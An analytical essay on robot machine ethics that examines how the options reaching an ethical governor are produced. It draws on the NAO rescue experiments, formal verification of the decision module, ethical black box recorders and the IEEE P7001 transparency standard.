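GenEth's list shows why the argument about the NAO robot doesn't extend to every generator. Most of the six actions are there for the patient's good, so they do well on the purpose test, but helping the patient is also the robot's job. Unlike an intercept point, a reminder to take medicine serves an assigned goal, so readers of GenEth's list wouldn't be surprised to find ethical considerations behind it. Designers who didn't care about the patient might still have included reminders if the customer had asked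 for them.

All five features fail the representation test and the experimental version of the value-change test, but a robot built by Bremner and colleagues passes both. Its ethical layer produces intercept points only if it predicts that the person will come too close to danger under every task the controller has proposed. The prediction of danger is in the code, and editing the distance that counts as "too close" can change which options the robot considers.

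It seems reasonable, then, to use the tests for different claims. An ethical purpose is enough to say that a generator embodies an ethical consideration. The claim that it reasons about ethics should also require that a represented value affects the options while the robot is running. By this standard, the NAO's controller used an ethical consideration but did no ethical reasoning.

### Which options come to people's minds

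Vanderelst and Winfield cite *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex* (Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, 2014) for their short list of options. Donoso and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 healthy people aged 18 to 26, according to *How does the brain adapt to different situations?*, a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute where Koechlin works. The participants did a task based on the board game Mastermind, in which players deduce a hidden combination from partial clues. The combination could change without warning, so a strategy that had been working might fail.

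Medical Xpress' *Upfront and personal* (2014) describes the design in more detail, based on an interview with Koechlin. Each participant did a series of 1,500 trials, and the team tested people in two sessions. The researchers could not observe which alternative strategies a participant was considering, so they inferred them from a computational model. In the model, people track the reliability of their current strategy and two or three alternatives. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, had already put the total number of strategies at three or four.

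This is weak support for giving a robot five places to walk to. Collins and Koechlin define a strategy as a flexible mapping between stimuli, actions and expected outcomes, so one strategy can produce many actions. The NAO's whole procedure for intercepting people might count as a single strategy. Vanderelst and Winfield also acknowledge that people may consider more options when they stop to reflect for longer.

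The roboticists kept the number of options small, as the model does, but didn't copy its way of finding new strategies. In the model, when none of the strategies a person is tracking seems reliable, the person creates a new one from long-term memory, tests it, and keeps or rejects it according to the results. The NAO's controller kept using the same procedure however poor its options were. The study behind the model can't show whether values affect what people consider, because its task had no moral content and strategies were evaluated only by how well they fitted the situation.

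In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, the psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) report three studies that separate people's immediate sense of what is possible from their explicit reasoning about it. They found that when adults have to answer quickly, they often treat immoral events as impossible by default. In their summary, which Bownds (2017) reprints in his blog post *A moralistic bias in our default representation of what is possible*, they add that people treat irrational actions the same way and that the bias shrinks when people reflect. So people seem to exclude bad ideas in general by default, including immoral ones.

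The finding has some independent support. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the result in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers collected data. Phillips and other psychologists have also found that children aged three to five judge immoral acts such as stealing to be impossible without magic, about as much as they do acts that break physical laws.

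Judging an act impossible is slightly different from failing to think of it. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, come closer to the robot's problem by reviewing research on which actions people consider at all. They conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* explains why this could be useful. There are infinitely many possible actions, and immoral ones are rarely good solutions, so ignoring them saves a lot of time.

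This research makes Dennis and Fisher's phrase "implicitly using ethical considerations" easier to accept, because it suggests that people's values can affect what they treat as possible before they consciously weigh anything. But the research is not evidence about the robot. The human default removes bad acts, whereas the NAO's generator added a helpful one. People also presumably acquire their defaults through experience, and their sense of what is generally valuable is their own, while a programmer gave the NAO its three points on a path.

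The human default would also be a poor model for the rest of a robot's reasoning. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Cushman and Phillips suggest that people may have a separate way of thinking about the bad things others might do. Phillips says it would be "a terrible idea" never to consider that anything bad could happen to you. Similarly, a driverless car has to predict that another driver might run a red light, even though it should never propose to run one itself.

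## Letting the ethical layer produce its own options

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues, including Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, published a redesign of the NAO robot that moved the intercept points from the controller to the ethical layer.

Bremner and colleagues argue that a veto is not enough to obey Asimov's clause about inaction, because the controller might not propose a rescue. Some part of the robot then has to produce that option, and they think it should be the ethical layer.

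The controller could instead propose everything the robot might do, as it did in both earlier Bristol robots, but the team has two objections. The first is the number of options. The e-puck's grid worked because the arena was small and easy to divide into squares. In most places it would be hard to choose the squares, and simulating all of them would take too long. The second objection is that changing the core controller gives up the benefit of a separate layer, which engineers can test on its own.

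The first objection doesn't apply to a controller that proposes five well-chosen places, like the one in the first NAO robot, but the second does. Anyone who wanted to know whether that robot would rescue people had to study its controller as well as its ethical layer. The new layer isn't fully independent of the controller either, since its simulator needs a model of the controller, and engineers who replace the controller may have to update that model.

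### One cycle of the new layer

The layer goes through these steps about once a second:

1. The controller proposes two options, going to object A and going to object B.
2. The simulator predicts where each option would leave the robot and the person.
3. The decision module checks how close the person would come to danger. If at least one option keeps the person far enough away, the module skips to step 5.
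4. If every option leaves the person too close, the module calls the planner, which adds three intercept points. The simulator then predicts the outcomes of these as well.
5. The decision module compares all the options and sends the best one to be turned into movement.

The simulator keeps the earlier robot's assumptions that the person walks in a straight line and that the person and robot both stop when they get close. It also assumes that the person doesn't know which objects are dangerous. It predicts where the person is going by extending their line of travel and picking the object closest to that line, whereas the first NAO robot relied on gaze.

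Let *C(s)* be the controller's options in situation *s*, *P(s)* the planner's three points, *d(a)* the person's predicted distance from danger under option *a*, and θ the distance that counts as far enough. The option set is then

*G(s)* = *C(s)*, if *d(a)* ≥ θ for at least one *a* in *C(s)*;

*G(s)* = *C(s)* ∪ *P(s)*, otherwise.

The decision module is a BDI agent, so the trigger in step 4 is an explicit rule. When every option fails the check, the program adds a belief that it needs proactive tasks, and that belief activates the rule, which calls the planner. An inspector can read the rule in the code, and the robot's log records each time it fires.

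The planner first finds the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time, then adds two equally spaced points further along. The first NAO robot's controller instead spaced out three points and dropped any that were out of reach. The new method should rarely have to drop a point, because the robot walked about twice as fast as the person and could stay ahead for the rest of the path if it could reach the first point in time.

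### A fixed order of priorities

The first NAO robot combined its predictions into a single desirability score. The new decision module keeps the measurements separate and applies them in a fixed order:

1. It prefers the option that keeps the person farther from danger.
2. If the person has given an order, it prefers the option that takes the robot closer to where it was told to go.
3. It prefers the option that keeps the robot farther from danger.
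4. It applies one of two supplementary rules about how likely an interception is to succeed.

The first three criteria correspond to Asimov's laws. Bremner and colleagues added the supplementary rules, 4a and 4b. Under rule 4a, if the person is still far from danger, the robot favours the point where it would wait longest for the person to arrive, because the extra time allows for errors in the predictions. Under rule 4b, if the person is close to danger, the robot favours the shorter walk, because walking carries some risk of falling.

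A later criterion matters only when the earlier ones end in a tie, and thresholds decide what counts as a tie. On the first criterion, option *a* beats option *b* if

*d(a)* ≥ θ > *d(b)*, or θ > *d(a)* > *d(b)*.

If both options keep the person at least θ from danger, both are good enough and the module moves on to the next criterion. The third criterion works in the same way. The second reverses the inequalities, because a smaller distance from the ordered place is better. (The formal definition in the paper prints all of these inequalities the other way round. Combined with the paper's ranking rules, it would make the robot prefer to leave the person nearer to danger. The paper's prose and the experiments fit the version given here.)

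Fixed thresholds also keep the comparisons consistent. Suppose the module instead treated two options as tied whenever their distances differed by less than 20 cm. Option *a* could tie with *b*, and *b* with *c*, while *a* beat *c*. Once later criteria settled the ties, *b* might beat *a* and *c* might beat *b*. This loop would leave no best option, so the selection rule would not fire. Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof in the supplement to their paper that their ordering has no such loops, provided no two options have exactly the same distance or time.

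The thresholds are ethical choices too, as Bremner and colleagues acknowledge. For example, raising the robot's own danger threshold makes it more likely to protect itself. The order of priorities, however, is the same in every situation. The team points out that ETHAN, the system for unmanned aircraft, could change its priorities with the context.

This ordering removes an ambiguity in the earlier robot, whose published formula scored rescuing the person against orders only slightly higher than obeying. In the new robot, no amount of obedience can make up for leaving the person in danger.

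### Five experiments with two NAOs

The arena was the same size as before, and one NAO robot again played the person. The person walked at about 0.02 metres per second and the robot at about 0.04. A was always the dangerous object and B the safe one. The supplementary rules were switched off for the first four experiments, which repeated the earlier NAO tests, and switched on for the fifth.

| Experiment | Person | Robot's objective | Outcome |
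|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, with no order | Goes to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, by the person's order | Goes to A despite the danger |
| Save human | Walks towards A | B, with no order | Stops the person, then goes to B |
| Save human and obey | Walks towards A | A, by the person's order | Stops the person, then goes to A |
| Save human with supplementary rules | Walks towards A | B, with no order | Stops the person nearer to A, then goes to B |

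In the first four experiments, the danger thresholds were 1.5 m for both the person and the robot. In the "save human" case, the controller's two options left the person too close to A, so the decision module called the planner. The module then had five options to compare:

| Option | Does the person stay far enough from danger? | Robot's own safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | No | Not decisive | Loses on the first criterion |
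| Go to B | No | Not decisive | Loses on the first criterion |
| Third intercept point | No | Not decisive | Loses on the first criterion |
| Second intercept point | Yes | Too close to danger | Loses on the third criterion |
| First intercept point | Yes | Too close, but farther away than at the second point | Chosen |

The person had given no order, so the second criterion didn't apply. The first intercept point won because it kept the person safe at less risk to the robot than the second point. The planner's third point failed the same test as the controller's options, so it helped that the evaluator also checked the planner's proposals.

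The simulator's estimate of the walking time was wrong, and during the rescue the robot reached the person from the side instead of waiting in the path as predicted. It still got close enough to make the person stop, because it kept updating its plan as it walked.

In the fifth experiment the robot chose the second intercept point under rule 4a. Since the robot was faster than the person, it gained more waiting time the further along the path it went. This time it was standing on the path when the person arrived. Bremner and colleagues count this as a better interception, though it took place much closer to the danger.

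That result can't be credited to the new rule alone, because the team also lowered both danger thresholds to 1 m, which they say the supplementary rules needed to work properly in such a small arena. With the thresholds at 1.5 m, the robot would probably have chosen the first point for its own safety before rule 4a applied. At 1 m, both points were safe enough for the person and the robot, so the choice depended on waiting time. None of the five experiments tested rule 4b.

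The paper shows one demonstration trial for each experiment. Bremner and colleagues say that each is representative of multiple trials with the same settings, but they don't give the number of trials or a success rate. They also didn't run the robot with the planner switched off, though the planner's contribution is fairly clear from the logs in the "save human" case, where both of the controller's options failed and two of the planner's passed. The experiments don't show how often the robot would succeed with real people, because the robot playing the person stopped whenever something came within half a metre, whereas a person could step round it and carry on.

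### What moved into the layer

A reader of the new ethical layer can see what produces the rescues, which wasn't possible with the first NAO robot's layer. The controller no longer has to propose points on anyone's path.

The rule for calling the planner determines when the robot looks for a rescue, but not which rescues the planner proposes. The planner is a separate process outside the BDI agent, and Bremner and colleagues describe its method as a heuristic based on assumptions about the ethical issues that will arise and on features of this particular test. The designers had still decided beforehand that the problem would be a person walking into danger and that the remedy would be for the robot to stand in the way.

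Another obvious remedy is to tell the person which objects are dangerous, since the simulator assumes they don't know. The planner can't propose a warning because every option in this design is a place to walk to. The robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built for the shell game could at least point.

The redesigned layer can produce its own options to protect people, as the first law requires, but it still depends on the controller's proposals to protect the robot, as the third law requires. The planner runs only when a person is in danger, so it doesn't help when every option endangers only the robot. In the self-preservation experiment, the robot's objective was A, and it stayed safe because the controller had also proposed B. If the controller had proposed only A, the layer would have had to choose it.

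The layer also stops looking once the controller has proposed one option that keeps the person far enough from danger. That option might mean disobeying an order or wrecking the robot. An intercept point might avoid both, but the layer would stop before the planner could propose it. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism, that the design's generality is limited because it produces proactive plans only after the given ones have failed its ethical rules.

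Their own robot, a domestic helper tested in simulation, looks for ways to help without waiting for a plan to fail. One part infers what a person is trying to do and helps them do it. Another predicts how the situation will develop with and without the robot's help, and compares how desirable the results would be. For instance, the robot might recommend an umbrella when rain is forecast. This approach is more general, but Buyukgoz and colleagues say it leaves ethics out. Its designers also have to supply the robot's possible actions, a list of the intentions a person might have and a measure of how desirable each state is. Searching all the time also gives up the benefit, which Bremner and colleagues wanted, of generating extra options only when the ordinary ones aren't good enough.

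### How new the redesign was

Dennis and Fisher had heard about the planned redesign from Paul Bremner and expected it to be the first concrete implementation of ethical proactivity in systems of this kind.

That claim needs some qualification. The shell-game robot already had a generation module inside its ethical layer, although it produced the same five options every time. Dennis and Fisher also describe a version of Arkin's governor that monitors conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can make a patient's face less expressive, which leads to misunderstandings. When the governor detects signs of trouble such as raised voices, it chooses a spoken intervention or a gesture. It acts only for ethical reasons, so it is hard to call it merely reactive. The 2019 robot seems to be new in combining an ordinary controller, an ethical test of that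 controller's options, and a planner that runs only when every option fails the test.

Dennis and Fisher also point out that a robot may need to find out what people want before it can tell whether it should intervene. For example, a home-support robot whose owner smokes might check that the owner understands the risks, and from then on allow the smoking. The 2019 NAO robot had no way to ask. It would have blocked a person who knew about the danger and had a good reason to approach it, such as an engineer on the way to repair a machine. Adding a question to the planner's list would give such a robot a less intrusive option, but the decision module would also need a criterion that favoured asking. Under the present criterion, the module always chooses to stand in the way if that keeps the person farther from danger.

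### Searching for better options

Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's heuristic doesn't generalise well, and they think that even in their simple arena its options are unlikely to be the best possible. In more complicated settings it could be hard to devise a heuristic at all. They also say that robots closer to real use may need a better simulation of how people make decisions.

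To replace the heuristic, which limits the planner to three points on a line, they suggest Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching a large space when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The planner would simulate a few options and score them. A statistical model called a Gaussian process would then estimate the scores of options not yet simulated, and how uncertain each estimate is. The planner would use these estimates to choose what to simulate next, favouring options with high estimated scores or high uncertainty. After several rounds, it would pass the best options to the decision module.

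The difficulty, which the team points out, is that the search needs a single score for each option and the score has to reflect how the decision module reasons. The module was designed to avoid such a score. A made-up example shows why the two are hard to reconcile. Suppose that the planner scores each option by the formula

*S* = *w* × *d* − *r*,

where *d* is the person's distance from danger, *r* is the robot's distance from the place it was ordered to go, and *w* is the weight on the person's safety. One option leaves the person 0.9 m from danger and the robot 3 m from the ordered place. Another leaves the person 0.8 m from danger and the robot exactly where it was told to go. With a danger threshold of 1.5 m, both leave the person in danger, so the decision module prefers the first option whatever the robot's orders. The score agrees only if 0.1 × *w* is greater than 3, which means that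 *w* must be above 30. If the person's distances differed by only 1 cm, *w* would have to be above 300. However large the weight, a small enough difference in safety will produce the wrong answer.

The thresholds add another problem, because standard Gaussian processes work best when similar options have similar scores, and similar options near a threshold wouldn't. Once both options keep the person at least 1.5 m away, extra distance no longer matters and the robot's orders suddenly do.

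A poor score wouldn't let a harmful option past the decision module, because the module would still compare the planner's proposals by its own rules. But it could steer the search away from the best rescue, so that the module never received that option. The score would also weigh safety against obedience, perhaps differently from the rules. Ethical values in the planner's formula would then shape the options, much as those in the first NAO robot's controller once did. Dennis and Fisher had already warned that optimising for several objectives at once makes ethical reasoning harder to inspect and verify. A search that only compared options two at a time could use the module's comparison rules directly, though Bremner and colleagues don't discuss one.

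No later robot is known to have such a planner, optimised or not. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a talk about her research, Dennis lists the governor's ability to generate alternative options as one of the advances of the 2019 work. But the same talk defines an ethical reasoner in general as one that takes the available actions, the situation and the ethical rules as inputs, and returns the actions it recommends or allows. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* had proposed a design with several specialised reasoners and a central arbiter, and left open whether any of them could request new options. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) turns a design of this kind into a general framework and tries it in two case studies, one utilitarian and one based on a logic of obligations. Its abstract describes agents that gather evidence, arbitrate and execute,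 but does not mention producing options.

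## What proofs and records say about options never produced

Bremner and colleagues gave people two ways to check the ethics of their 2019 robot. They produced a formal proof about its decision module and fitted a recorder that logged its decisions. They believe the proof made it the first formally verified ethical robot. The proof and the log cover only the options the robot considered. If someone came to harm because the robot never considered the right option, an inspector could study both and find nothing wrong.

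A proof about an evaluator establishes something like this: if the evaluator chooses option *c* from the option set *G(s)*, then

no option *b* in *G(s)* beats *c* under the ethical rules.

Whether the set was good enough is a separate matter. With *A(s)* again standing for everything the robot could do, *d(a)* for the person's predicted distance from danger and θ for the distance that counts as far enough, the set is adequate for the person's safety if

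some *a* in *G(s)* has *d(a)* ≥ θ whenever some *a* in *A(s)* does.

The statement about *c* doesn't imply that the set of options is adequate. If the generator proposes only one terrible option, the statement is true because *c* has no alternatives. Deleting options doesn't make it false either, because even if an engineer removes the chosen option and runs the evaluator again, the statement will be true of the new choice.

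### The rescue without its intercept points

In the "save human" experiment, the person walked towards the dangerous object A, and the planner had three intercept points. Nobody ran a version without those points, so what follows about that version is an inference from the published rules, not a result.

Without the planner, *G(s)* is {A, B}. In the real trial, both options left the person inside the 1.5 m danger threshold. Under the stopping rules, if the robot goes to B, nothing blocks the person, who gets to within about half a metre of A. If the robot goes to A and arrives first, it stops half a metre short and the person stops half a metre from the robot, so the person ends up about 1 m from A at best.

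When both options fall below the threshold, the first criterion favours the greater distance, so the evaluator would probably send the robot to A. The team counted anyone within 1 m of A as having encountered danger, so the person would be on the edge of danger or inside it. The first intercept point would have kept the person at least 1.5 m away.

The evaluator has still obeyed all its rules:

| Rule | Why choosing A from {A, B} obeys it |
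|---|---|
| Keep the person from danger | Going to B would leave the person even closer to danger |
| Obey orders | The person gave no order |
| Protect the robot | B is safer for the robot but worse for the person, who comes first |

### What the 2019 proof covered

The team wrote software to translate the decision module's Python code into a form that the model checker Agent Java PathFinder can explore. The checker then ran the module with every possible combination of inputs. The options in this model were bare labels, such as "task1" and "task2". Whenever the module compared two options on a criterion, such as the person's distance from danger, the checker tried each possible answer: the first is better, the second is better, or neither is.

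As a result, the proof doesn't depend on assumptions about how people move or how accurate the simulator is. But the model contains no arena or people, so a label could equally stand for an intercept point or a walk to the far wall.

Bremner and colleagues checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. In words, where *c* is the chosen option and *b* is a rival:

- *c* doesn't put the person in significant danger or, if it does, *b* puts the person in greater danger.
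- If *c* leaves the robot farther than *b* from where the person ordered it to go, then *b* puts the person in more danger.
- If *c* puts the robot in more danger than *b*, then *b* either leaves the robot farther from the ordered place or puts the person in more danger.

The accepted manuscript also gives these as logical formulas, and two of them don't match the prose. If the comparison symbol means "is preferable to", as the paper says, the formula for the first law forbids the robot from choosing an option that is better for the person than the alternative. A correct program would fail it. The formula for the third law swaps the person's danger with the robot's, so its condition never arises in a correct program and the formula would be true but uninformative. Both are probably slips in the write-up, since the reported results make sense only for the properties as the prose describes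 them. The formulas are worth checking against the published version before use.

The checks succeeded, but the time they took rose steeply with the number of options:

| | Two options | Three options, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

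Without the added assumptions, the team gave up on the three-option case after a week because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Two options form one pair, and each of the three criteria based on Asimov's laws has three possible results for that pair, which makes 27 combinations. Three options form three pairs, which makes 27³ = 19,683 combinations, and five options form ten pairs, which makes about 200 trillion.

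The team also wanted to prove that the module always ends up choosing something. That check failed quickly because the checker included comparisons that couldn't occur in reality, such as loops in which each of three options beats the next. The team therefore added two assumptions. The first was that comparisons on each criterion are transitive, so that if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*. The second was that the overall ranking is also transitive and no two options can each beat the other. With these assumptions, the check succeeded in about three days.

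That last result adds little to its assumptions, because if one option in every pair beats the other and there are no loops, some option must come out on top. The main support comes from the informal proof in the supplement by Bremner and colleagues, which excludes exact ties. A tie on the final criterion would leave the module with no best option, so it would select none. The team lists removing the restriction on ties as further work.

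### Three options or five

In the "save human" experiment, the module compared five options, two proposed by the controller and three generated by the ethical layer. The checker never handled more than three. Bremner and colleagues say the three-option case is sufficient because the ethical layer generates three additional tasks, but that count omits the controller's two.

The paper omits a better argument for stopping at three options. The module selects an option only if it beats every rival in a one-to-one comparison. An option that loses to one rival is ruled out however many others are added, so the three properties should carry over to any number of options. The check that the module always chooses something should carry over too. If five options have no overall winner, the ranking must contain a loop, and where one option in every pair beats the other, any loop implies a loop of three.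 This is reasoning on paper and assumes that the program goes through all five options correctly, but it makes the gap between three and five seem fairly harmless.

The planner's absence from the proof matters more. The engine the team verified contains the two rules for selecting a task but not the rule that calls the planner, and none of the reported properties mentions that rule. If a programming error stopped the robot from ever calling its planner, all the properties would still be true, but the robot would be choosing between A and B as the person walked into danger.

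### The 2015 check of the whole robot

An earlier verification did include the robot's moves and surroundings. For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the e-puck robot's consequence engine in a language designed for model checking and put it in a simulated 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two people started along one side, and at each step each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot's options were to move in a straight line to any square.

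The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it couldn't prove that the people never fell. It found situations in which the hole lay between the robot and a person about to fall, so no straight path to them avoided the hole. The team then proved a weaker property: if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell.

This failure is more useful for studying option sets than the successful proofs of 2019. Because the model included the moves, the search could find a situation in which none of them would rescue the person. Allowing moves to bend might help. A move could cross the whole grid in one step, but only in a straight line, and a route with a bend might have reached the person in time.

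The same paper reports a check of the consequence engine by itself, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision or the robot in a collision. The checker proved that if the engine selected an action that would put the person in the hole, the other three actions would too. This confirms that the engine's priorities were in the intended order. But the same result would hold for a robot with no rescue among its options, so a designer who ran only this check would not have discovered the problem with the hole.

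Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also exported the model of the whole system to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, one person never fell and the other fell with a probability of 0.71875, so both survived about 28% of the time. In the physical trials, at least one person survived about 58% of the time, and both survived about 9% of the time.

The paper attributes the mismatch mainly to its crude grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step and the people moved at random instead of steadily. The robot's first move also contributed. It always went to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and that put the hole between it and the second person. The engine couldn't foresee this because it simulated one action at a time. The paper acknowledges that such an engine can't tell when an action will leave the robot with only unethical options later.

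Bremner and colleagues instead concluded from the mismatch that it is hard to extract an accurate model from Python code that is closely tied to the rest of a robot's software. Their automatic translation addresses that problem well, but it wouldn't make a crude grid more realistic. The 2019 verification avoids the issue by leaving the physical world out of the model, so it can't find a situation with no rescue.

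### What the ethical black box records

The 2019 robot's recorder is an ethical black box, an idea that Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, based on aircraft flight data recorders. The 2019 version logs where everything is, which options the robot evaluated and how each scored on each measure. It also logs the decision module's beliefs, the rules it applied, the results of its comparisons and the option it chose. Every entry has a time stamp.

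An investigator can use this record to reconstruct why the robot preferred one option to another. The log also shows each call to the planner. The published list of the log's contents includes the planner's proposals, but not the reasons for them or any possibilities that the planner or the robot's ordinary controller considered and discarded first.

The omission isn't serious for this planner. Its method is simple, and the team published the code, so an investigator could rerun it on the recorded positions and see how it arrived at the three points. This would be harder with the optimising planner the team suggests for the future. An investigator would want to know which options that planner had rejected and which scores led it to reject them.

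In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) expected that a black box recording the states of a robot's ethical reasoning before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible if the fault lies in the evaluator. In the rescue without intercept points, however, the log would show that the robot chose correctly between two bad options, but not why it had only two.

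### Asking why the robot did not do something

Charisi and colleagues also propose that robots in people's homes should have a "Why did you do that?" button, which would make the robot explain its last action. People who have been let down by a robot may be more likely to ask why it did *not* do something. How well the 2019 log could answer depends on what happened to the missing action:

| What happened to the action | What the log contains | Where the full answer is |
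|---|---|---|
| It was an option, and another option beat it | The action, its scores and the comparisons | The log |
| The planner could have proposed it, but the decision module never called the planner | The beliefs that made the call unnecessary, but not the action | The log and the planner's code |
| The planner considered it and dropped it | Nothing about the action | The planner's code, run again on the recorded positions |
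| No part of the robot could propose it | Nothing about the action | Design documents, or the designers |

Suppose the person asks why the robot didn't shout a warning. No part of the robot could propose one. If the robot answered from the log, it might reply that standing in the way was the best option. That would be true of the five options it had, but the person would probably take it to mean that the robot had considered a warning and rejected it.

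Charisi and colleagues suggest that investigators replay a robot's internal simulation to see what alternatives it had. A replay would show only the options that the robot generated. A more useful test, which goes beyond their suggestion, would be to add the missing option and run the simulator and the evaluator again. If the evaluator now chose the new option, the rules were fine and the generator was at fault. If it still chose the old one, adding the option would not have helped. If the missing option were a warning, somebody would first have to extend the simulator, because the 2019 version doesn't model how people react to being told about danger.

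Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who work on the black box recorder, describe its data as part of a wider investigation. Investigators can also read the code and interview the designers. But they have to know that the option set needs investigating, and they have little reason to look there when the logged decisions are all correct.

### What the standards ask for

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for the recorder, five years after the original proposal. The draft specifies the format of each record down to the number of characters. For the robot's running data, only time stamps and a checksum are required. The optional fields include motor positions, touch sensors, camera images and spoken commands.

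An optional field for decisions holds a code for the robot's next action and, if the manufacturer wishes, a short reason. In the draft's example, the field records that a wheeled robot turned left, with the reason "obstacle detected". The draft has no field for the other actions the robot considered or for how it came to consider them. Manufacturers could put this information in a field that the draft leaves free for their own use, but they are not required to, and another company's investigators might not know how to read it.

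In this respect, the draft specifies less than the 2019 robot already recorded. One practical reason is that the draft covers social robots in general, and many of them have no separate list of options to save. Another is that storage is limited, so the recorder overwrites the oldest data when it is full.

A broader standard might cover what the recorder leaves out. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE that covers all autonomous systems, including software such as chatbots. The standard identifies five groups who need transparency: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5. Each level from 1 upwards has a requirement that an assessor can test.

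The draft defines transparency as a transfer of honest information relevant to "the causes of some action, decision or behavior". The information can come from the system or its designers, and it can include records of development decisions. This definition covers the reasons for an option set, because a missing option can be one of the causes of what a robot did. A designer's notes may contain the only explanation of why the option was missing.

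A definition that covers option generation doesn't create a duty to record it, though. Winfield and colleagues say accident investigators need to know the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, details of the internal decision-making process. They don't single out how the system produced its options, and a manufacturer could reasonably take "decision-making" to mean the choice between them. The binding requirements are in the individual levels, so finding out whether any level imposes such a duty requires checking the text of the final version, IEEE 7001-2021.

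How a team uses the standard also depends on who the information is for, since an investigator would need quite different information from a member of the public. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used the final version to design a robot's behaviour towards the public. The robot gave people more and better information as they interacted with it, and used gestures and signs to help.

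### What a partial proof is worth

The proofs have some value even though they cover only part of the robot. Charisi and colleagues think that fully formal verification of a complete, complex system is likely to be unrealistic, because the task is so large and because some components, such as learned ones, don't use symbols that a checker can reason about. They argue that proofs about core parts still provide some evidence, and that users or regulators can decide what risk to accept as long as they know how far the verification went. For the 2019 robot, users and regulators would need to know that the verification starts with the options already in place.

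Because the proof applies to whatever options the module receives, engineers can improve the planner without redoing it. If a robot with a verified evaluator fails to save someone, investigators can largely rule out the ranking rules and concentrate on the robot's beliefs, predictions and options.

Dennis and Fisher similarly recommend verifying the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the components that supply its evidence. In their proposed design, the underlying autonomous system proposes the options, and they don't say who should check whether it proposes enough of them.

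Some of a proof's assumptions can be checked while the robot is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write their assumptions in a formal notation called a trace expression. Software converts this into the environment that the model checker uses and a monitor that runs on the finished robot. If the monitor detects that an assumption doesn't hold, the robot is in an "unverified" state, and the monitor can react. The team presents this as a way to deal with the assumptions behind the three-option proof, but doesn't report fitting a monitor to the NAO.

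Engineers could use the same approach to monitor the option set, although the paper doesn't suggest it. The assumption would be that at least one option keeps the person far enough from danger. The 2019 layer already applies this test to the controller's proposals to decide whether to call the planner, but the published design doesn't repeat it on the planner's proposals. If none of those passes either, the module still picks the best option available. A monitor that repeated the test could record the failure or call for human help. In the rescue without intercept points, it would raise the alarm as soon as it detected that A and B were the only options.

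Such a monitor couldn't show whether the generator had missed a rescue or no rescue was possible, because that depends on every action the robot could have taken. It would also rely on the simulator's predictions, so the alarm wouldn't sound if the simulator wrongly predicted that the person would stop in time.

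## Putting ethical rules openly into the production of options

Designers can write the ethical considerations that shape a robot's options as rules that an inspector can read. These rules can remove options or add them. For example, a ban on driving through crowds removes some routes, and a duty to warn people about danger adds a warning that none of the robot's errands would call for.

Even when a duty is stated explicitly, someone still has to program the options for fulfilling it, such as the ways a robot could warn a person. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* compares programming frameworks for agents that take account of norms, meaning explicit obligations and prohibitions. One of them, JaCaMo, alerts an agent to a new obligation but has no built-in mechanism for reasoning about norms.

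### Constraints inside each behaviour

Arkin's governor checks a response after the robot's controller has produced it. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin also recommends designing ethical constraints into the behaviours that produce the response, an approach he calls ethical behavioral control.

In his architecture, several behaviours run at once, such as avoiding obstacles and following a target. Each one turns what the robot senses into a recommended response, and a coordinator combines the recommendations. In simplified notation, if behaviour *i* recommends *r*ᵢ with weight *w*ᵢ, the robot's overall response is

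ρ = *C*(*w*₁*r*₁, *w*₂*r*₂, …, *w*ₘ*r*ₘ).

Let *P* be the set of permitted responses. The governor makes sure that ρ is in *P*. Ethical behavioral control applies the test earlier, by allowing any behaviour that could involve lethal force to recommend only responses in *P*. The coordinator therefore never receives a forbidden response.

Permitted recommendations can still combine badly. Suppose a person is standing in front of a robot, and one behaviour recommends steering 30 degrees left while another recommends 30 degrees right. Either turn would miss the person, but a coordinator that averaged them would drive straight ahead. This example isn't Arkin's, but it shows why a robot with constrained behaviours still needs a final check, and Arkin recommends using both.

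Ethical behavioral control puts the limits on each behaviour in that behaviour's code, where an inspector can see them. This makes the rules harder to update, because engineers have to find and change every behaviour that a new rule affects. The governor instead keeps the laws of war in one database and the rules for the current mission in another, so engineers only have to change the second database for a new mission.

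The constraints also only remove responses. This suits Arkin's purpose, since a military robot usually does no harm by never considering a particular strike. Such constraints would help much less with a domestic robot that never considers a rescue, because they can't add the missing option.

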